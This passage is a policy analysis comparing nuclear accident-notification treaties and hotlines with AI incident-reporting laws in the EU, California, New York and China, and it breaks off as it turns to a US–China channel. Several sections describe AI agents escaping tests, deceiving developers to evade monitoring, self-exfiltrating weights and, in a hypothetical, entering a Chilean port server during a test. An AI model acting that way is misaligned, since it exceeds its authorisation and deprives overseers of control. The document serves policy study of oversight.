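A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1.23 am on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Contaminated air first reached Sweden on 27 April, but the Swedish authorities only learned of it at about 10 am on 28 April, after monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant set off an alarm as employees were leaving.

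Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant evacuated all non-essential personnel in case its own reactors were leaking. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), reports of raised radiation then came in from a research centre 200 kilometres away, Sweden's other nuclear plants, Finland and Denmark. A defence laboratory that ran air filters to detect nuclear weapons tests analysed a fresh sample from Stockholm. The mixture of radioactive substances showed that they came from a reactor accident, and weather data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 pm the laboratory had listed five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

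Sweden had worked out in three hours what had happened and roughly where. When its embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet authorities about a severe accident, they denied it, and they did not confirm it when asked again that afternoon, according to the Kyiv Post. Ukrinform's *Chornobyl* recounts that Sweden also threatened to take the matter to an international body. Time magazine reported that after six hours of denials, a Moscow newsreader read out a four-sentence statement at 9 pm. The statement gave neither the time of the accident nor the amount of radiation released. UPI (1986) described the accident as the first nuclear accident the Soviet Union had ever acknowledged.

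Almost 68 hours after the Chernobyl explosion, Soviet officials asked Sweden and West Germany how to put out a reactor fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands Flee Soviet Disaster*. By hiding the accident, they had also delayed getting help with it.

A prompt warning would have given Sweden up to a day to prepare before the cloud arrived. Sweden's main precaution was to keep cows indoors so that radioactive iodine on the grass would not get into their milk, and the authorities never thought iodine pills necessary. The delay therefore probably did less harm in Sweden than near the reactor, where evacuation of the closest town did not begin until the afternoon of 27 April.

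### The Early Notification Convention

Governments responded by adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) lists 133 parties, including the United States, China and Russia.

The text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to notify if:

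- an accident involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel;
- radioactive material has escaped or is likely to;
- the material has crossed a border or may do so;
- the release could matter for radiation safety in another state.

The duty to notify covers private companies as well as state-run plants, because it extends to "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". A similar phrase in an AI agreement would make the US government responsible for reporting an incident at OpenAI.

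The state must "forthwith" tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, and every country that the release affects or may affect. The IAEA then informs all the other parties and its own members. Each party must have a contact point that is available at all times.

The first notice needs to give only the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then promptly send whatever else it knows about the facility, the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective steps. It must also give the "assumed or established cause", so it can send its best guess and correct it later. It may mark this further information as confidential and should, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer an affected country's questions promptly.

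The Convention has two weaknesses. It sets no deadline in hours and does not define how large a release must be to matter for another country's safety. The government that had the accident makes that judgement first, and may be tempted to decide that the release is too small to report.

Nuclear weapons are not on the list of facilities. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents outside the list, so each government decides whether to report a fire in a missile silo. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China and the Soviet Union, said they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. Governments negotiating an AI agreement will probably also want to leave out military systems. With a voluntary clause, an official who wants to send a warning would at least have a procedure and an address for it.

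### Ruthenium-106: an accident without an owner

At the end of September 2017, monitoring stations across Europe began to detect ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal not normally present in the air. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) describe the event as probably the largest single accidental release from civilian reprocessing, the chemical treatment of used nuclear fuel.

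The IAEA asked 43 states in the region whether they knew of an event that could have released the ruthenium-106, and none did. Wind models pointed to the southern Urals in Russia, where there is a large state-owned reprocessing plant called Mayak. Its parent company, Rosatom, said there had been no incidents at any of its sites. It also said that only one Russian monitoring station, in St Petersburg, had found any ruthenium-106, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

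Russia's weather service contradicted this in November. At two stations near Mayak, it found ruthenium concentrations 986 and 440 times higher than in previous measurements, according to the Eurasian Research Institute. Bellona (2017), an environmental organisation, reported in December that a senior Mayak official had taken a small step towards admitting that the ruthenium could have come from the plant. Rosatom continued to deny it.

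Russian officials suggested other sources, including a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) used about 1,300 measurements of air and fallout to rule out a satellite. It also ruled out Romania, which had recorded some of the highest levels.

The deputy director of a Russian nuclear safety institute made the better argument that, if Mayak were the source, the soil around it would contain hundreds of thousands of times the normal concentration of ruthenium. Outsiders could have tested that claim, but ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106* records that European nuclear regulators asked about taking measurements on site and did not get a positive answer. An international commission set up by the same institute met twice in 2018 without agreeing on the source.

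Hopp and colleagues later compared an air filter used in Vienna during the release with four used before and after it. The ruthenium matched used fuel from a Russian-designed civilian reactor, not fuel used to produce plutonium for weapons. By 2020 outsiders had good evidence of the kind of fuel involved, but no government had accepted responsibility.

Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the Convention. ASN, the French nuclear regulator, wrote in *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that no country had told the IAEA it was the origin, "as required by" the Convention. But ASN found that the levels in France and other European countries had no consequences for health. French experts estimated that food might have exceeded European safety limits only within a few tens of kilometres of the source, an area that would be entirely inside Russia.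 Russia could therefore have argued that the release never mattered for safety in any other country.

ASN's reading is more convincing, because the Convention also covers a release that "could" matter. In the first hours, the operator of a leaking plant probably would not have known how much was going abroad. An AI agreement should likewise base the duty to notify on what the sender reasonably fears at the time, so that a government cannot excuse its silence because the damage turned out to be small.

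The Soviet Union needed help with Chernobyl because the reactor was still burning, but the ruthenium release was over within days, so whoever caused it had little to gain from admitting it. An AI incident that has already stopped would be similarly easy to deny, so requests for verification might produce only denials. The victim's government should still ask, since a false denial can become embarrassing when other evidence appears, as Rosatom's did.

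### One duty for accidents, unauthorised acts and mysteries

Fifteen years before Chernobyl, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971). It requires each country to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.

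If a missile explodes on a submarine near the other country's coast, the cause could be leaking fuel, an officer who tried to launch it without orders, or something nobody on board understands. The duty to notify is the same in each case, so the government does not have to find out the cause before sending a warning. The country whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.

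This agreement is the closest precedent for reporting AI misuse and loss of control through one channel. "Accidental" covers technical failures, "unauthorized" covers people misusing a weapon, and "unexplained" covers incidents whose cause is not yet known. The agreement does not cover attacks ordered by a government, since no government would announce one. An AI agreement with similar wording would cover an AI agent used for extortion and one that had escaped from a test, but not a state's own espionage.

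Each country must also warn the other if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. This duty could apply if an AI agent broke into an American or Russian warning network, whether or not anyone had directed it to. The agreement covers only the United States and Russia.

The duty to notify is hard to enforce because a notification may reveal a weakness. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system mistakenly detected five American missile launches. An officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. Telling Washington would have meant admitting, during a very tense year, that the system could not be trusted. The incident became public only in the 1990s. A government whose AI system had malfunctioned might stay silent for the same reason.

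### The leaders' hotline and the risk reduction centres

The 1971 agreement made the leaders' hotline the main route for urgent messages. The United States and the Soviet Union had set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the leaders took hours to arrive. It carried written text because a leader could misunderstand a spoken remark or answer too quickly. Staff tested it constantly, but leaders used it only for exceptional events, such as the Arab–Israeli war of 1967.

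In the early 1980s US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner led a group that proposed centres with a broader role. The centres would watch for nuclear dangers around the clock, stay in contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism and discuss each side's nuclear forces. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how negotiations narrowed the idea. The US delegation suggested several roles, but the Soviet delegation wanted to limit the centres to nuclear matters. In September 1987 the two governments agreed on centres that would mainly send the notices required by other treaties.

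| | Leaders' hotline | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1963 | 1987 |
| Who sends messages | National leaders | Staff at the US State Department and the Russian defence ministry |
| Usual messages | Tests, with rare messages between leaders | Missile launches, treaty data and line maintenance |
| Approval from the top | Needed | Not needed for notices in an agreed format |

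The US centre has staff on duty 24 hours a day who translate incoming messages and send them to the right agencies. They and their Russian counterparts test the line every two hours by contacting each other. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the two centres still exchanged 2,073 notices under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but both governments kept the line working and said they would continue to announce ballistic missile launches.

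A line used for routine notices can also carry an unusual message. On 11 September 2001, after hijackers attacked New York and Washington, the United States put its forces on higher alert. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the risk reduction centre to notify Russia that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with Norway's 1995 launch of a research rocket. Norway had notified Russia's foreign ministry in advance, but the notice never reached the people operating the warning system. When they detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. As with OpenAI's email in Australia, the government received the warning but did not pass it on to the right people.

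These cases suggest that the centres are useful, but they are weak evidence that the centres prevent wars. Putin also telephoned President George W. Bush on 11 September to offer help, so the written notice may not have been decisive. A notice sent through the Russian centre in 1995 might not have reached the right officers. Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, has reason to think well of the system, but she and Zhukov acknowledge there is little public evidence of cause and effect.

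### Adding cyber incidents

In 2013 the United States and Russia began using the centres for notices about cyber incidents. The same agreement provided for technical exchanges between their computer emergency teams and a telephone line between senior security officials. The two governments therefore assigned technical details, formal notices and crisis calls to separate groups of people.

The United States can also use its centre to send cyber notices to members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body that includes Russia. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the first such notice concerned SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used software. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

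In October 2016 President Barack Obama warned Putin not to use hackers to disrupt the US election. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the warning as a use of a direct line between the two governments, but accounts differ on whether it went through the leaders' hotline or the centres' cyber channel.

The US centre rarely handles cyber notices. It counted 26 from 2017 to 2022, including those exchanged with OSCE members, compared with almost 12,900 notices under New START. New START specified exactly which events officials had to report, such as the movement of a missile, whereas governments disagree about which cyber incidents are serious enough to report. They are also often each other's main suspects in such incidents. One well-timed message could prevent a crisis, so the low number doesn't prove that the cyber channel failed, but it does show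 that governments may set up a line and then rarely use it.

An AI channel would have the same problem unless governments agreed to exchange routine messages. They could begin with regular tests, updates to contact details and short notices about flaws that developers have already fixed. Each message would matter little, but staff would learn before an emergency how to translate a message, whom to send it to and how to confirm that it was genuine.

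### Calls that China did not answer

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island without permission with 24 people on board. The US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, tried to reach Chinese officials, but they did not answer the embassy's calls for hours. He met an assistant foreign minister about twelve hours after the collision.

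The presidents had had a direct line since 1998, but the calls that failed were ordinary ones from the embassy. American officials complained that it was hard to get anyone in China to answer the phone in a crisis. Chinese officials may have been waiting for the military's account and for their leaders to agree on a position, and it was a Sunday. In its public explanations, the Chinese government addressed the collision itself, saying that the American aircraft had turned suddenly into the fighter. The United States said that the fighter had flown dangerously close. China held the crew for 11 days.

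On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. The Pentagon said that the two militaries needed open lines of communication, particularly at such moments. China's defence ministry replied that the United States had acted irresponsibly by using force and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

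This was a political decision, not a failure to staff the line. China had already cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Diplomats still spoke, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken met China's senior diplomat Wang Yi two weeks after the balloon came down.

The balloon also shows how hard it can be to separate misuse from loss of control. The United States called it a spying operation, while China said it was a civilian weather airship blown off course. Both could have been partly right. American analysts later considered whether a spy balloon had drifted off its intended route. China gave its public explanation on 3 February, the day after the Pentagon announced it was tracking the balloon. If China had told the United States earlier that a balloon was off course, without discussing its purpose,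 the explanation would have been easier to believe.

Chinese officials object that crisis lines may encourage the United States to carry out risky patrols near China by making the consequences seem manageable. Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote a Chinese government paper from August 2023 that accuses unnamed states of creating crises even as they call for lower nuclear risks. It argues that governments should put preventing crises ahead of controlling them. This objection is weaker when an AI agent has escaped its operators, because that can happen without either government provoking the other. It is stronger when a government wants to talk about the consequences of its own hacking.

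### Staffing, routine and permission to answer

Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a Chinese government that is not used to exchanging routine messages without constant oversight by senior officials. But China exchanges military information with Russia and some Central Asian countries under agreements from the 1990s, and it has an agreement with Russia to announce ballistic missile launches. It can therefore send routine notices when its leaders have approved the arrangement in advance.

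An AI line would need that approval as much as it would need staff. A duty officer who needs a minister's permission to reply at 3 am is of little use to a hospital under attack. The two governments should agree beforehand that duty officers may confirm receipt, pass a warning to network defenders and ask technical questions. None of these steps would mean accepting the sender's account or admitting fault. Officers should still refer accusations and threats of retaliation to their leaders.

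The governments should also promise to keep the technical line open when they suspend other talks. They might break that promise, as China's refusal in 2023 suggests. Routine use would make a breach easier to notice, because one side would see within hours that the other had stopped answering tests. One reason to keep the line separate from the Super Intelligence Dialogue between Washington and Beijing is that either government might suspend the dialogue during a dispute over Taiwan or trade.

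### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Governments own their nuclear weapons and license every reactor. By contrast, private companies develop most advanced AI systems, and their customers run them on rented computers in many countries. Anyone can copy an open-weight model. A government can have a fully staffed contact point and still be unaware of an incident, as the US government may have been unaware of the Medicare breach during the weeks that OpenAI was investigating it.

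Other countries can also collect their own evidence of a radioactive release, whereas the developer or operator usually holds the decisive records of an AI incident. Victims may have the network addresses used in an attack, but these are a less dependable guide to its origin than wind is to the source of radiation, because an attacker can route traffic through another country.

After a nuclear accident, the wind also helps governments judge which countries to warn and how long those countries have. The Chernobyl cloud took about a day to reach Sweden. An AI agent can enter systems on several continents in the same hour, so a government may not know which countries are at risk. Sending the first warning through a body like the IAEA, which can pass it to every country, would be safer than guessing which ones to warn.

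Nuclear treaties also gave the risk reduction centres something definite to report, because officials could count missiles and inspectors could check some of the figures. A government could not use a comparable count to judge whether an AI company was safe, since the same model can behave well in one setting and break into other people's systems in another.

The Early Notification Convention requires governments to report accidents at private plants, but it works only if the plants tell them. Nuclear regulators can make such reports a condition of a plant's licence. Most AI developers do not need a licence to build or run a model, so governments would need other laws to require reports from them.

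## AI incident reporting laws that would supply a channel

The European Union and California require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. China requires reports of serious cybersecurity incidents. These reports give a government information it can pass on to other states. Without them, it depends on the news, its intelligence services or what companies choose to disclose. Legislators did not design these duties for cross-border warnings, though, and an AI agent could break into a foreign server without clearly triggering any of them.

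### Who must report, and how soon

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers a separate duty for high-risk AI systems.

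The deadlines for general-purpose models are in a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets them by consequence:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

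The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, and the company does not need to explain the root cause in its first report. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The deadline for each of these triggers is the same whether a criminal directed the model or nobody did. A signatory in Anthropic's position would have had five days to report the GTG-1002 espionage campaign after learning that its model had contributed to a serious breach.

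California's duty is much narrower. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
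- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit such deception do not count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. GTG-1002 would probably not have qualified, because people approved the main steps and nobody is known to have been hurt.

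The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four kinds of incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that SB 53 has no equivalent limit and may reach developers outside California.

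New York also requires each large developer to name three people who will answer questions from the state or other governmental entities. A US contact point that received an urgent question from abroad could use that list to reach the right person. This would have helped Australia in the Medicare case if Australia had been the one asking questions.

In China, the main duty to report falls on the organisation whose network is damaged. Under national measures for reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious incident within one hour, and most other operators within four. The measures cover attacks, software flaws and human error, and an operator that does not yet know the cause can send the basic facts first. The Chinese government could therefore learn within hours that an agent had damaged a Chinese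 power company. But the measures probably would not require a Chinese developer to report that its agent had entered a foreign power company's network.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI also require providers to tell the authorities when they find users breaking the law with their services. The measures set no deadline in hours and do not cover models not offered to the public in China.

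| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China's cybersecurity measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident with a known or reasonably suspected link to the model | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, or reasonable belief that one has occurred | Network incident above a set level of seriousness |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others |
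| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | Sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure; provincial cyberspace offices for most others |
| Confidentiality | AI Act's confidentiality rules | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and personal data |
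| Misuse | Yes, if the consequences are serious | Only if stolen or altered weights lead to injury, or the harm is catastrophic | Same as California | Yes, if the incident is serious enough |
| Loss of control without injury | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach or damage to infrastructure or property | Only with catastrophic property damage or some deception of the developer | Same as California | Only if the incident is serious enough |
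| Near misses | Only as background to a report on a serious incident | Only some cases of deception | Same as California | No |
| Models used only inside the company | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, with a link to New York | No separate rule |

### How the texts define loss of control

SB 53 makes loss of control a reason to report but does not define it. The bill lists it among the possible results of "malicious uses and malfunctions", and its definition of catastrophic risk includes the similar phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Neither passage makes clear whether the developer must be unable to stop the model or whether the model ignoring its instructions is enough.

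Whether an incident must be reported therefore depends mostly on whether it injures someone. One patient hurt by an agent that its operators cannot stop would be enough to require a report, but $900 million in damage without any injuries probably would not, because the losses would fall short of the catastrophic level.

The Code of Practice defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The possible sources it lists include self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed.

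However, the Code's definition sets out which risks companies should assess before and after releasing a model, not which events they should report. The reporting rules refer to deaths, damaged infrastructure and cybersecurity breaches. These breaches include "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model or an intruder takes the model's weights out of secure storage. A company could therefore find clear evidence of loss of control and not have to report it until it led to one of these events.

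### A harmless break-in during a test

Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model on programming tasks. The model finds an old password, enters a server at a port in Chile, reads some internal shipping schedules and leaves when the test ends. It changes nothing and hurts nobody. Staff discover the intrusion four days later. The model is large enough for SB 53 to apply, and the company sells an earlier model in Europe and has signed the Code.

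Under SB 53 the company probably has nothing to report. Nobody stole the model's weights, the port suffered no catastrophic harm, and any loss of control injured nobody. The remaining ground for a report is deception, but an agent that uses an old password to enter a server has not necessarily deceived its developer. Even if it had disguised its traffic to get past the company's monitoring, the company would still have to decide whether this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

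The exception for evaluations would not help the company, because programming tests are not designed to elicit deception. If the company had been testing whether the model would evade monitoring, it could probably rely on the exception even though the server in Chile was real. An AI agreement should not copy that exception for tests that affect outside systems.

California might still learn of the intrusion later, because large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. But the company could leave the port out if its assessments had not covered the intrusion, and a summary that arrives weeks later is too late to serve as a warning.

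The result would be the same under New York's law, provided that the model had a link to the state. The law's "reasonable belief" rule makes it easier to establish that an incident has occurred but does not expand the kinds of incident that count. An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, came closer to covering the port. It covered cases where a model autonomously did something other than what a user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and it did not require an injury. The amended law has no such category.

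It is less clear whether the Code requires a report. The intrusion is arguably a loss of control as the Code defines it, because the company could not reliably direct its agent. But the duty to report depends on whether the intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach. If it was, the company must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved.

The case for reporting is that the Code names cyberattacks as an example of such a breach. Signatories also agree to track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development, and to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing risk.

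The case against is that the Code gives priority to definitions in the AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. Reading a few shipping schedules probably leads to none of these. The test model is also not on the market, and *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used for research and development before a company markets them. *EU AI Act*, from the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

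A cautious company would report the intrusion, but one that preferred to stay silent would have a respectable legal argument. Small changes to the story produce very different duties:

- If the agent had copied its own weights to the port's server, the Code's five-day deadline would apply much more clearly. California and New York would still require no report unless someone was injured or the copying involved deception of the kind they cover.
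- If it had irreversibly disrupted the port's operations, the Code would allow two days. Neither state would require a report unless the damage was catastrophic.
- If a crane under its control had broken a dockworker's arm, New York would require a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days.

The states' 24-hour rule has a similar gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has already happened. A developer that knew its agent had just gained access to a hospital's oxygen supply might have no duty to warn anyone until a patient was hurt.

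The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal are not known to have injured anyone, so SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report them. If the Code's five-day deadline applied to the Medicare breach, it expired more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia.

### Sending a report abroad

None of the AI-specific laws requires a government to pass a report to a foreign one. SB 53 allows California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services to send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. Federal officials could pass on a report they received, but California does not have to send them one, and must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and national security before it does.

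New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The law does not define that phrase, which could be read to include foreign governments. But the surrounding text refers to coordination between agencies and to the state's attorney general, so a court might well limit it to American bodies. New York also has good reason to leave contact with foreign governments to the federal government.

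The 24-hour rule might let a developer notify a foreign authority directly. In both states, the developer must tell an authority "with jurisdiction" that is appropriate to the incident. If an agent endangered patients in Chile, that authority could be Chilean. Neither law expressly provides for this, and a company's lawyers would probably call an American agency first.

The AI Office already serves 27 countries, which gives the EU an advantage. Article 78 of the AI Act also allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators in countries outside the EU. Those countries must first agree to keep the information confidential, and such agreements take time to negotiate. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions while respecting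 trade secrets. Under China's measures, reports go up through the country's own authorities.

The laws also differ in how much information they would give a government to pass on. California's and New York's forms cover the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not who the victim is or which countries are at risk. Reports under the Code cover the victim, the model, the chain of events and any action the company recommends to the authorities. An official could use a good report under the Code to warn Chile, but with a California report might first have to ask the company for more information.

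### The OECD's common reporting framework

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, including when it happened, how severe it was, whom it affected and what kind of AI system was involved. Most of the criteria are optional. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission aims to align EU reporting with the framework wherever possible.

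Shared fields would make reports from different countries easier to compare and translate. If Chile and the United States recorded the port intrusion under the same headings, researchers could see that the two reports described one event. Over several years, researchers could also check whether similar intrusions were becoming more common in many countries or only in those with the best reporting.

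The framework cannot by itself make the two countries' data comparable. If Chile's law required a report of any unauthorised access, while California's required one only when someone was injured, an intrusion that injured no one would appear only in Chile's figures. The OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards also does not determine which hazards a developer must disclose.

The framework is not binding. It gives governments no right to an answer, sets no deadline for warnings and provides no secure channel for sending them. Most of its criteria help people learn from an incident after the emergency is over. A port under attack, for example, needs the intruder's network address long before anyone classifies the economic sector or the type of model.

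### What Washington can learn from developers

The federal government appears to have no general requirement for AI developers to report incidents as of December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and national security in June. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026), the order sets up a voluntary framework in which companies can give the government access to their most capable models for 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider whether their release plans should allow for this access. Officials who examine a model before release may find that it is good at hacking, but they will not learn from the test what its agents do three months later.

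The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary. On 3 December administration officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying it out. CNA (2026) reports these milestones:

- by 31 December 2026, the companies will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for introducing internal controls;
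- by 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The incidents at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal fit that description of unexpected access, yet the milestones include no duty to report such an event to the government, a victim or another country. An auditor might discover an intrusion that a company had missed, but nothing in the White House's account of the meeting obliges the auditor to tell anyone outside the company.

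Washington could fill the gap with a federal reporting law. California and New York already allow their agencies to accept compliance with a federal duty in place of the state's if it is at least substantially equivalent, although New York would still want copies of the reports. A federal law could also weaken reporting, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order that seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. If Washington removed the state duties without replacing them, the American side of the channel with China would depend even more on what companies chose to disclose.

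Both state laws define catastrophic risk to exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A federal agency that lost control of an AI agent would therefore have to notify the national contact point under separate rules, which would probably be classified.

### Burden, secrecy and early reporting

Some companies think the existing duties go too far. Meta refused to sign the EU Code, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and complained that the Code went far beyond the AI Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Latham & Watkins also warn that the Code's detailed requirements may conflict with companies' existing procedures. The port example shows that the uncertainty is real, but defining a serious incident more clearly would reduce it more than weakening the duty would.

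The Code's drafters expected only about five to 15 companies to face its strictest obligations, and these companies can afford staff to report a break-in. The drafters acknowledged that hundreds of models might soon exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations, and they wanted the Commission to revise it. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, and the law fines only developers with annual revenue above $500 million for failing to report.

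A better complaint is that the laws duplicate reporting. A company might have to report one incident to New York within three days, to the EU's AI Office within five and to California within 15, under different definitions. The states' equivalence clauses cover only federal rules, so a report to the AI Office would not satisfy either state. Governments that want a cross-border channel could accept one another's forms for the first notice, even if they disagreed about what later reports should contain.

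The penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. New York originally allowed up to $30 million for repeated violations but cut this to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster. A company that expects an incident to damage its reputation might risk a fine rather than report it.

There are better arguments on both sides about keeping incident reports secret. California's legislators exempted the reports from public records requests because disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But the public would see only anonymised annual summaries, from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York, so outsiders could not easily check whether officials had acted on a report. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* emphasises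 that governments need alerts about serious incidents, and confidential reports can provide them. However, neither state's law requires officials to tell the owner of an affected server.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's law has no such protection. Even in California, an engineer worried about a break-in at a foreign port might not meet that standard, and the law does not protect an engineer who calls the port's government.

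New York had the sharpest dispute over early reporting. According to City & State (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul's proposal, like California's law, gave companies 15 days to report and required a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators won a 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents both as improvements on California's law.

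Companies have a fair reason to want more time, since an early report may be wrong and a false alarm can waste officials' time or damage a product's reputation. But both states allow a company to amend its report, and neither penalises a statement about catastrophic risk that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. With those protections, a company loses little by reporting on a reasonable suspicion, while the owner of a compromised server may gain days to change passwords and preserve evidence.

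## The United States–China incident channel agreed in September 2026

When a company reports an incident to its own government, another country benefits only if that government passes the report on. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for passing on such reports. Each government announced it in a single sentence, and neither has said publicly what counts as an incident or who will answer a call.

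### From Geneva to Shenzhen

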